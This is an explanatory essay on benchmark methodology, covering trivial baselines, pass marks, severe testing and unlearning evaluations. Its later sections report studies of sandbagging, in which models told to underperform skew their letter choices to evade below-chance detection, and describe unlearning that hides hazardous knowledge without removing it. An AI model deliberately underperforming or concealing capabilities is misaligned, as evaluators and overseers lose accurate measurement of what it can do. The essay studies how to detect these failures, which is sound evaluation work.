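The easiest response is to publish the do-nothing score beside the models' results. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes this as a separate item, and Zhu and colleagues found that nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not report results for a trivial agent. The tenth, GAIA, got credit for reporting the results of a search engine, which is a more capable baseline than an agent that does nothing.

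Publishing this floor warns readers about scores near it, but it doesn't distinguish the first two agents in the table. The evaluator should therefore also report success rates for refusal and action tasks separately, which requires no new runs. Averaging the two rates is not a good substitute, because the do-nothing agent passes all the refusal tasks and none of the action tasks, so its score would rise to 50 per cent.

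A more demanding scorer would require evidence that the agent investigated before it refused. It could search the agent's messages for a phrase from the fare rules, but the output-everything agent would pass if the phrase appeared in the data it printed. Checking the log for a booking lookup instead would catch both trivial agents, as long as the output-everything agent printed the data without making individual lookups. But an agent could look up the booking and ignore what it found, and a strict rule might fail an agent that found the fare type another way.

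The second problem is why Bercovich argues that tests should grade outcomes rather than process. The Terminal-Bench rubric he quotes forbids a task from requiring a particular text editor, for example, but makes an exception for verification that prevents cheating. Checking for a booking lookup could fall under that exception if every valid solution needed one.

A judge model could read the whole log and decide whether the agent had investigated properly. Shao and colleagues tested a similar judge on 53 hand-labelled runs from a science benchmark, where it had to detect agents that copied answers from the source paper. It found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions; the other three runs were excluded from the comparison. Detecting copied answers differs from detecting a missing investigation, so these figures are only a rough guide. But a judge with similar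 error rates would be better suited to selecting runs for human review than to deciding scores.

The best evidence that an agent did the work is often something the work leaves in the final state. Bercovich wrote a task in which an agent had to install Windows XP inside a virtual machine. The tests searched the virtual disk for 12 system files, compared the screen with images of the login page, and looked for an account picture that would exist only if the setup scripts had run. In the refund task, the evaluator could require the agent to record its decision and the rule behind it in the database. The do-nothing agent would then fail, because even a correct refusal would change the database. If most refusals had the same reason, a script that always recorded that reason could still score well, so the evaluator should run it as another baseline.

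An evaluator can also pair each task where the agent should refuse with one where it should act. For example, a customer requests a refund for a non-refundable ticket in one task, and the same customer sends the same message about a refundable ticket in the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing fails the refundable version, and an agent that refunds every ticket fails the non-refundable version, so both score zero. An agent that decides each request by coin toss would pass a quarter of the pairs on average.

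Pairing doubles the number of runs and lowers the scores of capable agents. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time on each version, and its errors are independent, it passes 64 per cent of the pairs. The method also works only if the agent can't tell the two versions apart without looking up the booking. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the evaluator would have to check that the customer never reveals the fare type.

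## Tests in which a low score is the reassuring result

A do-nothing agent passes the airline refund task because the right outcome is an unchanged database. Some safety tests work this way throughout. They check whether a model has dangerous knowledge, whether it helps with harmful requests, or whether further training has removed a skill. A low score is good news in each case, so a trivial system passes by scoring low.

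A scorer that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse on a test of ability but safer on a test of dangerous knowledge. On the 100-question test, the faulty scorer that compared capitals with a lower-case key would make every model look safe, including one that knew all the answers. Such a fault may also go uncorrected for longer in a safety test, because developers have much less reason to question an undeserved zero there than on a test of ability.

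| Trivial system | Why it looks safe | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | It never helps with a harmful request | Share of harmless requests it answers usefully |
| Emits gibberish | It never states a dangerous fact | General ability and output quality |
| Always gives one letter | It scores near chance on a balanced key | How often it chooses each letter |
| Returns nothing | It scores zero if unparseable outputs count as wrong | Coverage |

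Counting unparseable outputs as wrong, the cautious policy on a test of ability, errs towards reassurance on a test of dangerous knowledge.

### Models that refuse everything

Suppose a test sends a model 100 harmful requests and counts how many it helps with. A script that always replies "I can't help with that" gets a perfect score of zero. Adding 100 harmless requests exposes the script, because it refuses those too.

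| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 4% | 93% | 89 |

The last column is the measure Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, with refusals in place of warnings. Any system that ignores the content of requests has an expected difference of zero, however often it refuses. Evaluators should still publish both rates. A model that answered 10 per cent of the harmful requests and 99 per cent of the harmless ones would also have a difference of 89 points, but many developers would consider it less safe.

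The harmless set also needs requests that share vocabulary with the harmful ones. If all the harmless requests were about cooking, a script that refuses any message containing "kill" or "steal" would do well, but it would fail on a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The scorer has to check for a useful answer. If it counts everything except a refusal as an answer, a model that emits gibberish appears to help with every harmless request.

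Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, apply a similar standard to unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. They require a model to decline questions about the forgotten material and keep answering all others. They also warn that refusal training can hide knowledge without removing it. A model may decline an open question and still pick the right answer from a list.

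A test of one unlearning method shows that a score can be too low to indicate ignorance. The test used questions about invented people, and one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people it was supposed to forget fell from 49.17 to 1.67 per cent. Random guessing would score that low only if each question had about 60 options. Either the model was avoiding the correct answer, which takes some knowledge of it, or many of its outputs named no valid option. Its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember rose slightly, from 42.20 to 43.97 per cent, so it hadn't started to refuse everything.

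### Unlearning and damaged models

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers often use it to test unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the usual interpretation that lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting, with random guessing at 25 per cent.

A model that can no longer write a sentence would also score about 25 per cent, and the scoring method can hide the damage. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes a common method, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This method records an answer to every question, so coverage is 100 per cent even for a model whose written replies would be nonsense. The evaluator therefore has to collect some written replies as well.

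The standard companion measure is a test of general ability such as MMLU. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several unlearning methods until their average WMDP accuracies were close to 25 per cent and within half a point of each other. The paper's own method kept an MMLU accuracy of 54.2 per cent, while one rival fell to 41.4 per cent. The WMDP scores alone would not have shown this difference.

Chen and colleagues report an even clearer case with gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less probable. On one model, it cut the score for written answers about the forgotten people from 0.613 to 0.221, lower than any other method except the new one. But the score for the people the model was supposed to remember also fell, from 0.575 to 0.220, so the model had become worse at answering questions about both groups.

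A test of general ability can miss damage to knowledge close to what was unlearned. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same fields, and Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted material, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose roughly 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and roughly 100-fold on the harmless ones, but didn't change on Wikipedia. This model would pass a check on general text, but a biology student might find it useless. Evaluators should therefore include harmless questions from neighbouring subjects.

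The target for a low score may also be wrong. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who checked 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions judged 20 of them harmless. The original model answered 58 per cent of the whole test correctly. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

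A model that scores 25 per cent on this test has probably overshot and lost some harmless knowledge too. The paper treats 30 per cent as a conservative estimate, because the harmless questions tended to be basic and the model may have found them easier than the rest.

### Nonsense that looks like forgetting

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models about news articles that the models were supposed to have forgotten. One question was about the number of a new bus route, and the correct answer was 669. When a model always chose the most probable next token, its reply began "Glory be to God, our creator". A scorer that only looks for 669 would count this as successful forgetting. But at least one of 64 random samples from the same model gave the right number.

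This seems to show that the model still retained the answer, but the comparison needs a negative control. A model retrained without the articles also produced 669 in the most revealing of its 64 samples. Choosing the worst of many samples gives any model many chances to produce the answer by luck, so only leakage above the retrained model's rate is evidence that unlearning failed.

Output quality needs a separate score. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model to flag gibberish, whether or not the answer is right. A clear refusal or a coherent wrong answer passes, while repeated words and garbled symbols fail. The line about God would probably pass as coherent, so the judge should also check whether a reply relates to the question.

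### Unreadable answers about hazardous biology

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, show how much an unlearning result can depend on how unreadable answers are scored. They tested a version of the small model Zephyr-7B that had been trained with the unlearning method RMU, and accepted an answer only if its first token was A, B, C or D. On WMDP's biology questions, 36.9 per cent of its answers met this condition, and 38.7 per cent of those were correct. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower the score to about 14 per cent. The original model had scored 66.5 per cent.

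| Assumption about the unreadable 63.1 per cent | Score |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 14.3% |
| Right as often as random guesses | 30.1% |
| Right as often as the readable answers | 38.7% |
| All right | 77.4% |

The 14.3 per cent in the first row is well below chance because answers are missing, so it doesn't show that the model has lost all its knowledge. A model that guessed a readable letter every time would score about 25 per cent. For a safety claim, the cautious figure is the one in the last row, which is higher than the original model's score. The written answers alone therefore can't rule out that the model kept all its knowledge.

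Jang and colleagues narrowed the range by looking at the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. Where the written answer was unreadable, the most probable letter was correct 25.2 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. They concluded that the badly formatted answers probably did not mask knowledge in the model. The model also gave readable answers to 95 of 100 general questions, so it could follow the format, and the hazardous questions seem to have triggered the bad output.

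A model treated with a different method, ELM, gave readable answers to about 90 per cent of the biology questions and got roughly 30 per cent of those right. If unreadable answers receive chance credit, the two models have almost the same overall score. Of these figures, only coverage, the share of questions that get a readable answer, clearly separates a model that answers badly from one that mostly doesn't answer.

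Letter probabilities at chance don't prove that knowledge is gone, though. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which the unlearning method RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Training the model on five examples of material it was supposed to keep then raised its accuracy to 62.4 per cent.

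Feng and colleagues accept this as a sign of weak unlearning but warn that retraining can raise a score without recovering any knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than the data, on questions about invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known, presumably because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written. An evaluator who retrains an unlearned model should therefore give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, and count only the unlearned model's extra gain. The 32-point rise came from only five examples, far fewer than the 100 or more that Feng and colleagues used, so surviving knowledge still seems the likelier explanation for most of it.

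### Models told to underperform

A model can also score low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Clinical psychologists test for exaggerated memory problems with multiple-choice questions, on which someone who remembers nothing should score at about chance. A patient who scores significantly below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models. Each model answered 500 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once with instructions to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10 per cent expected by chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent.

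Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, but it did so by favouring certain positions in the list. It gave E as its answer 31.8 per cent of the time and F 26.1 per cent. Cacioli measured the change with normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ q_k × ln q_k) / ln K,

where q_k is the share of answers that are option k and K is the number of options. H is 1 if a model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. A model that split its answers evenly between E and F would have an H of 0.30. Llama's fell from 0.977 to 0.793.

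These positions might have reflected how the test's writers arranged the options. To check this, Cacioli rotated the ten options by a random number of places for each question in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Before rotation, entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681, a larger drop than in the earlier study. Rotating the options hardly changed how often Llama chose each position.

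| Llama-3-8B, told to underperform | Original order | Rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| Answered E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Answered F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| Answered G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

In the rotated version, Llama was told to do badly and was right 72.1 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. Its accuracy without that instruction was 38.0 per cent, so the instruction made it much more accurate on questions whose answer was at E, the position it chose most often.

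Llama's overall preference for E, F and G was stable, but the content still influenced which of them it chose. If Llama had ignored the content, it would have chosen E equally often whatever the correct answer was, and its accuracy when E was correct would have been about 50 per cent instead of 72. It also chose the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3 per cent of questions, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation of a fixed position habit.

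This explains why the below-chance test missed the underperformance. Choosing by position alone gives 1/K on a balanced key, and any knowledge the model still uses raises the score above that. Llama's accuracy with the instruction was 21.7 per cent in the original order, which looks like the honest result of a weaker model. To score below chance, a model has to identify the right option and avoid it. Qwen and Phi could do this when Cacioli asked them to choose the least likely answer, and Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4 per cent in economics, but the general instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do it.

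A more elaborate instruction made the shortcut more extreme. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told two 8-billion-parameter Llama models to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9 per cent of questions and scored 9.9 per cent, almost exactly chance. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the model knew nothing, although it had scored 38.4 per cent with an ordinary prompt. The model also always chose I when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question.

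Low entropy in a model's letter choices is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove sandbagging, since the compressed model Cloe answered A to almost every question without being told to underperform. It also doesn't prove that a model has stopped using what it knows. Under the ordinary instruction to underperform, both Llama models were still more likely to be right on questions they had answered correctly before than on the others. The most useful comparison is with the same model's letter choices under a normal prompt.

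Cacioli wrote all three studies, which cover prompted models described as having about 7 to 9 billion parameters, although Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion. Only Llama models showed the strong shift. It is unclear whether anyone has published the same analysis for larger models. Cacioli suggests that larger models may be better at recognising correct answers from their content and avoiding them, in which case their letter choices could look normal and the below-chance test might work for them.

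### What a low score needs beside it

Checking for odd patterns within one set of answers can miss underperformance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistic that flags a model if its successes and failures don't fit its overall level, such as when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the statistic caught models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly. Detecting a uniform drop requires a genuine result from the same model for comparison.

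*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging by comparing each model's answers under two conditions. The model first answers questions with no sign that they belong to a safety evaluation. The test then presents only the questions that model answered correctly as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a wrong answer is hard to attribute to ignorance. However, the test excludes runs in which the model submits no answer, so a model that stopped answering in the evaluation would drop out of the result. Reporting the share of runs with an answer under both conditions would reveal this.

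A low score is evidence of inability only if the same pipeline gives a high score to a system known to have the ability. For unlearning, the obvious control is the original model, tested with the same prompt, length limit, parser and scorer. If the original model also scores near chance, the low score after unlearning is not evidence that the ability was removed.

A high score from the control is necessary but not sufficient. The original Zephyr model scored 66.5 per cent in the test by Jang and colleagues, yet the same parser could read barely a third of the unlearned model's answers. The control should therefore write as much like the tested model as possible. Where no such control exists, the evaluator can use the same format to ask the tested model about harmless material from neighbouring subjects that it is known to have kept. If it answers those questions readably and well, broken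 output and blanket refusal are much less likely to explain its failure on the dangerous ones.

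## Setting a pass mark that can be both met and missed

Passing a test is informative only if a model without the ability would probably have failed, and failing it is informative only if a capable model would probably have passed. The pass mark therefore has to be above the floor by more than sampling error, and below the score that a competent reference system reliably reaches.

Let b be the floor, r the true accuracy of the reference system and X the number of correct answers. A usable mark m meets two conditions:

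P(X ≥ m, if accuracy is b) ≤ 5%

P(X ≥ m, if accuracy is r) ≥ 90%.

The 5 and 90 per cent figures are conventions, and an evaluator who worries more about one kind of mistake can change them. The reference system has to work out its answers from the questions, as the tested model does. An oracle scores 100 because it has the answer key, so its score doesn't show that anyone could reach a mark of 95 by solving the problems. Some questions may have a wrong or ambiguous key, and even an expert would lose credit on those.

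In Terminal-Bench's paired check, the two required scores are 0 and 1, so any mark between them works.

### How many correct answers are enough

Under strict scoring, always answering A gets 40 per cent on the invented 100-question test every time the script runs. But the evaluator wants to know about questions of this kind in general, and another 100 from the same source might include 36 or 45 whose answer is A. The calculation therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a population in which A is correct 40 per cent of the time. On such samples, a system with a true accuracy of 40 per cent gets 40 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9.

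Under the exact binomial distribution, a system at the floor gets 48 or more right about 6.4 per cent of the time, and 49 or more about 4.2 per cent. So 49 is the lowest mark that a system at the floor has less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching. Malik and colleagues' rule of two standard errors above the majority share would set the mark at 50.

The table repeats the calculation for tests of different lengths.

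| Questions | Lowest mark | Passes at 40% accuracy | Passes at 45% accuracy | Passes at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 (65%) | 2.1% | 6% | 42% |
| 50 | 27 (54%) | 3.1% | 13% | 84% |
| 100 | 49 (49%) | 4.2% | 24% | 99% |
| 200 | 92 (46%) | 4.9% | 42% | over 99.9% |

On 20 questions, a model with 60 per cent accuracy gets 12 right on average, one short of the mark, so it fails more often than it passes. If that model is the reference system, no mark on a 20-question test meets both conditions, because the mark must be at least 13 to keep out the trivial system and at most 9 to let the reference pass 90 per cent of the time. With 50 questions, the limits are 27 and 26, so they still conflict, but only by one question. With 100 questions, any mark from 49 to 54 meets both conditions.

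A model with 45 per cent accuracy does better than any constant answer, but it would fail the 100-question test three times in four. The evaluator would need about 830 questions to give the model a 90 per cent chance of passing.

### Severe testing

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo bases a general account of evidence on a similar idea. Under her severity requirement (Mayo, 2024), there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false.

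Suppose the claim is that a model's accuracy on questions of this kind is above 40 per cent. With a mark of 49, a system whose true accuracy is 40 per cent fails about 96 times in 100, so if the model passes, the claim has survived a fairly severe test. With a mark of 35, the same system would pass about 87 per cent of the time. A pass would then be poor evidence for the claim even if the model were excellent, because the severity of a test depends on how likely a bad model is to fail it.

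Mayo (2019), in *Severity*, distinguishes a weak version of the requirement from a strong one. Under the weak version, a claim lacks evidence if its test could hardly have found a flaw. This applies when a baseline reaches the mark. The strong version adds that passing a test highly capable of finding flaws is positive evidence for the claim. Failing baselines are not enough to meet the strong version, since the test must also be capable of detecting other flaws.

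The requirement applies equally to the claim that a model lacks an ability. On the 20-question test, a model with 60 per cent accuracy fails 58 per cent of the time, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A test can also be too sensitive, and Mayo and Spanos (2006) argue that severity guards against this as well as against too little sensitivity. With 10,000 questions, the lowest mark that meets the 5 per cent condition is 40.82 per cent, and a model with 41 per cent accuracy reaches it about two times in three. A pass on such a test is evidence that the model beats the floor, but not that it does so by a useful margin. An evaluator who cares about the margin should decide in advance on the smallest accuracy that would matter and use it in place of the floor. With 100 questions, a pass mark of 59 is needed to show that a model's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent. The model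 with 60 per cent accuracy would reach that mark only about 62 per cent of the time, so the test would need more questions.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

The mark of 49 assumes a known floor of 40 per cent. Often the evaluator knows only what a baseline scored on the same questions the model answered, and that score also depends on which questions happened to be sampled. McNemar's test handles this by counting only the questions that exactly one of the two systems got right. If neither system is better, each is equally likely to have got any one of these questions right.

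Two models can both get 49 right, against 40 for always answering A, and still provide different amounts of evidence.

| | Hesitant model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 40 A questions | 38 | 30 |
| Correct on the other 60 | 11 | 19 |
| Questions only the model got right | 11 | 19 |
| Questions only the baseline got right | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of a split at least this good, if neither is better | 1.1% | 6.8% |

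The hesitant model mostly answers A, but its other answers gained it 11 questions and lost it two. The independent model gained 19 and lost ten, which luck could more easily explain. A test that treated a model's score and the always-A score as coming from separate sets of questions would give a figure of about 10 per cent for both models, because it ignores which questions were answered correctly.

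When there are several baselines, the model has to beat all of them. A model that beats the modal-letter script may still do no better than a script that chooses the longest option. Because the model must succeed in every comparison, the evaluator can test each one at the 5 per cent level without correcting for multiple comparisons. A model that is no better than one of the baselines can pass only if it beats that baseline by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent. A rule that let the model pass by beating any one baseline would be far weaker, and each added baseline would weaken it further.

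It's safer to run the paired test against every baseline than against only the highest-scoring one. The result depends on how much the model's and the baseline's answers overlap as well as on their total scores, so a slightly lower-scoring baseline can be harder to beat by a statistically significant margin.

### A preregistered mark that a probe missed

Some recent studies have missed the pass marks they set. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's internal state contains information about a route the model decided not to take. Although the study tested internals rather than behaviour, the same reasoning about pass marks applies.

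Gemma-4-31B-it read a description of a small network of states and chose one of two branches. A probe then had to identify a particular state on the other branch from six candidates. It got credit only if it was right in both of two related networks, so independent random guesses would score 1/36, or 0.028. Sion required the probe to beat four baselines, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval above zero in each comparison. Sion finalised these rules and the trained probe before opening the sealed test data. On 293 pairs of networks, the probe scored 0.020.

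| Baseline | Its score | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word representations | 0.000 | +0.020 | +0.007 to +0.038 |
| Best of three probes trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to +0.020 |
| Text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Identifying other states, then eliminating them | about 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to +0.020 |

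Sion declared the hypothesis not met. If the average of word representations had been the only baseline, the same probe would have passed.

However, this kind of probe may have been unable to reach the pass mark. In later checks, Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named outright. The probe's failure was therefore weak evidence about what the model represents, even though the model had chosen the right branch often enough to meet a separate requirement.

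In a follow-up with a redesigned task, the probe first had to pass a control by identifying a state on the chosen branch with at least 80 per cent accuracy. It reached only 39.9 per cent, so Sion classed its failure on the unchosen branch as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer of the model, the probe reached 88.6 per cent on the control. On the unchosen branch, it scored 52.1 per cent in the condition designed to rule out shortcuts, which is not clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This negative result is easier to interpret because the probe had passed the control, though Sion treats it as exploratory.

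### An analysis that nobody could score

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) probed the internal state of Ouro-1.4B for intermediate results of arithmetic problems. As a sanity check, the preregistered study also probed for the last digit of the largest number in the question. That number had just appeared in the model's input, so a working probe might be expected to find it. The probe was right 40.8 per cent of the time, exactly what always guessing the most common digit would score.

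Shalev Merin therefore listed the main analysis as "unscorable" instead of reporting that the intermediate results were absent. Further experiments supported that caution by showing that the original probe had failed to find a digit that was present. When the prompts differed only in that digit, a probe trained on the differences read it from the same position with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy.

The same paper describes a way to set a mark where no simple floor exists. Shalev Merin wanted to detect a signal that follows the arithmetic operation rather than a general mixture of the inputs, and simulated 420 cases containing only copies and mixtures to see how large the statistic could get without that signal. The largest value was 0.19, and Shalev Merin set the mark at 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30. None of 420 new simulations reached it.

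A mark of 10 would also have excluded every simulation, so the method had to detect a real signal as well. On two controls where the model was about to write a computed value, the statistic was 0.65 and 0.48, well above the mark. An earlier version failed its control because it compared how accurately a probe could read different combinations of the inputs. Near the answer, the probe could read almost any combination with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the accuracies could not distinguish between them.

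The protocol also has a middle verdict, "unclear", for results between the threshold for a yes and a lower threshold for a no. This avoids treating a result just below the upper threshold as evidence of absence. The drawback is that many results are classed as unclear.

### How much the cutoff matters

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip. A task counts as passed if a judge model gives the result an overall score of at least 85 per cent and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The paper also recalculates the pass rates with other cutoffs for 19 combinations of model and agent software.

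| Cutoff | All 19 combinations | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 29.87% |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 22.08% |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 9.09% |
| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 3.90% |
| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 3.90% |

A headline that agents fail two-thirds of everyday tasks depends partly on the cutoff. At a 95 per cent cutoff, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two leaders at the standard cutoff, passes nine of 77 tasks, and two combinations pass none. Failing at that cutoff is weak evidence about an agent, because even the best agents nearly always fail.

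The ranking of agents changes less with the cutoff than the pass rates do. At cutoffs between 75 and 90 per cent, its correlation with the ranking at the standard cutoff stays at or above 0.94, and at 95 per cent it falls to 0.868. Evaluators who only want to know which agent is best can therefore choose the cutoff fairly freely, but they need a reason for the particular cutoff if they want to say that an agent is good enough to use.

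With any cutoff, small errors by the judge can also change whether an output passes. When Huang and colleagues had the judge score the same outputs five times, the standard deviation of each output's scores averaged 1.4 points. If the errors are roughly normal, an output that deserves 86 would score below 85 about one time in four.

A fixed pass mark can also become easier or harder to meet, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues rescored one set of outputs 30 days later, its average fell from 68.98 to 61.42 per cent as the pages changed. Fresh runs by three agents showed no general decline, so a fair comparison requires agents to be run and scored at about the same time.

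### A floor measured only once

A trivial system's score can vary from run to run, so a mark based on one run may be too low. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited claims that models can improve themselves by training on their own answers. Their negative control was a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, put through the same evaluation without any further training. It can solve many of the problems, so it isn't a degenerate baseline in the usual sense, but it cannot have improved.

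The expansion rate, a common measure of improvement, takes the problems that the original model never solved in, for example, 128 attempts and gives the share that the trained model solves at least once. When Xu and colleagues evaluated the frozen model twice, it never solved 25 problems in the first evaluation but solved 7 of them in the second, an expansion rate of 0.280.

Luck alone can make a problem look newly solvable when the model has not changed. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 28 per cent chance of failing all 128 attempts. After such a run, it has about a 72 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128 attempts.

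The frozen model had only one correct attempt on each of its seven new problems, so requiring two would have lowered its rate to zero. But that result relied on a single comparison. Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, because each of their training runs began with one. Pairing these in both orders gave 110 comparisons, over which the stricter measure averaged 0.058. One self-training method had scored 0.048, about the same as an untrained model. If the floor were assumed to be zero, that score would have counted as a small gain.

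Xu and colleagues needed nine evaluations of the untrained model to keep the estimated floor within 0.02 of the full estimate. With only four, the estimated floor ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four they used.

They replaced the threshold with an exact statistical test for each problem, comparing the trained model with all 1,408 attempts by the untrained one. As a check, they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and tested it as if it were a trained model. None of the eleven evaluations showed an improvement under this test.

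The positive control was distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. In the main comparison on 60 competition problems, the test found improvement on 36 after distillation and 19 after a form of self-training. Of the 21 problems on which the results differed, 19 showed improvement only after distillation. An exact McNemar test, which is paired, gave a p-value of 0.00022, while an unpaired test gave 0.0015. But on the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference was five to two and not significant. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems that the original model rarely solved.

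### The argument, premise by premise

When a model passes a test with a well-chosen mark, the argument that it has the ability runs as follows.

1. Each baseline lacks the ability by construction.
2. The baselines ran properly, through the same prompts, parser and scorer as the model.
3. A system at the level of the best baseline would probably miss the mark.
4. The evaluator fixed the mark before seeing the model's results.
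5. The model reached the mark.
6. So the model's score probably doesn't come from any strategy that the baselines represent.
7. No other way of scoring that well without the ability is plausible for this model.
8. So the model probably has the ability.

Steps 6 and 8 are conclusions and the rest are premises. Premise 1 is usually true, though a script that repeats yesterday's electricity prices may make a reasonable forecast. The evaluator can check premise 2 by running the baselines with a deliberately broken scorer. Premise 3 is the arithmetic of the 100-question test. If a baseline reaches the mark, premise 3 is false and the argument fails, whatever the model scored.

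The step from 6 to 8 relies mostly on premise 7, which no baseline run can establish. That premise depends on what the evaluator knows about the test and the model, such as whether the questions were in the training data.

A model's failure is informative only if a positive control reaches the pass mark. Degenerate baselines can't show that the mark is reachable, because they would also fail a test that nothing could pass.

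When an evaluator screens many models and few have the ability, a pass may not show that a model probably has it. Suppose only five of 100 models have the ability, with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and the others are at the floor of 40 per cent. With a pass mark of 49 per cent, all five capable models will usually pass, along with about four of the other 95. Nearly half of the passes are then false, although each model faced the same severe test. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes finding well-tested claims from finding highly probable ones. To estimate the probability that a model has the ability, an evaluator must also estimate how common the ability is among the models tested. A second, independent test of the models that passed would remove most of the false passes.

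### Baselines that are too weak

A critic can attack premise 7 by pointing to a better trivial strategy that nobody ran. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24 on average. A constant prediction scores zero on this measure, so the models seem to have some self-knowledge.

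Stronger comparisons removed that impression. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself gave a correlation of 0.28, and using other models' answers about themselves as the prediction gave 0.35. The models seem to have known how AI systems tend to behave, and that was enough to produce the original result.

Mayo (2022) argues in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* that the better of two poorly supported hypotheses is still poorly supported. Likewise, a model can beat a weak baseline and still perform poorly.

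An evaluator can treat the floor as provisional and design each new baseline to test a specific rival explanation for a model's score. Suppose someone finds a script that scores 45 per cent on the 100-question test by choosing the longest option. The lowest acceptable mark rises from 49 to 54, and a model with 50 correct answers no longer passes. The reference model with 60 per cent accuracy still reaches 54 about 91 per cent of the time, so the test is still usable. If the script scored 50 per cent, the evaluator would need a longer test or better questions.

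A baseline should not be so strong that it has the ability being tested, because a model can show that ability without beating it. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of the others, with a correlation of 0.53. They use this figure to estimate how much behaviour the models share, and say that a self-prediction method need not beat it. An evaluator can decide whether a comparison belongs in the floor by asking whether it shows a way to score without the ability. The question about AI agents in general belongs there because the claim was that a model knows something about itself in particular.

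### Marks chosen after the results

An evaluator who sees that a favoured model got 46 questions right can find reasons for a pass mark of 45. A system at the floor reaches 45 about 18 per cent of the time, but the real risk of a false pass is higher, because the evaluator might have chosen 43 if the model had scored 44. Trying several parsers or prompts and reporting the one that passes also raises the risk. With five independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 23 per cent.

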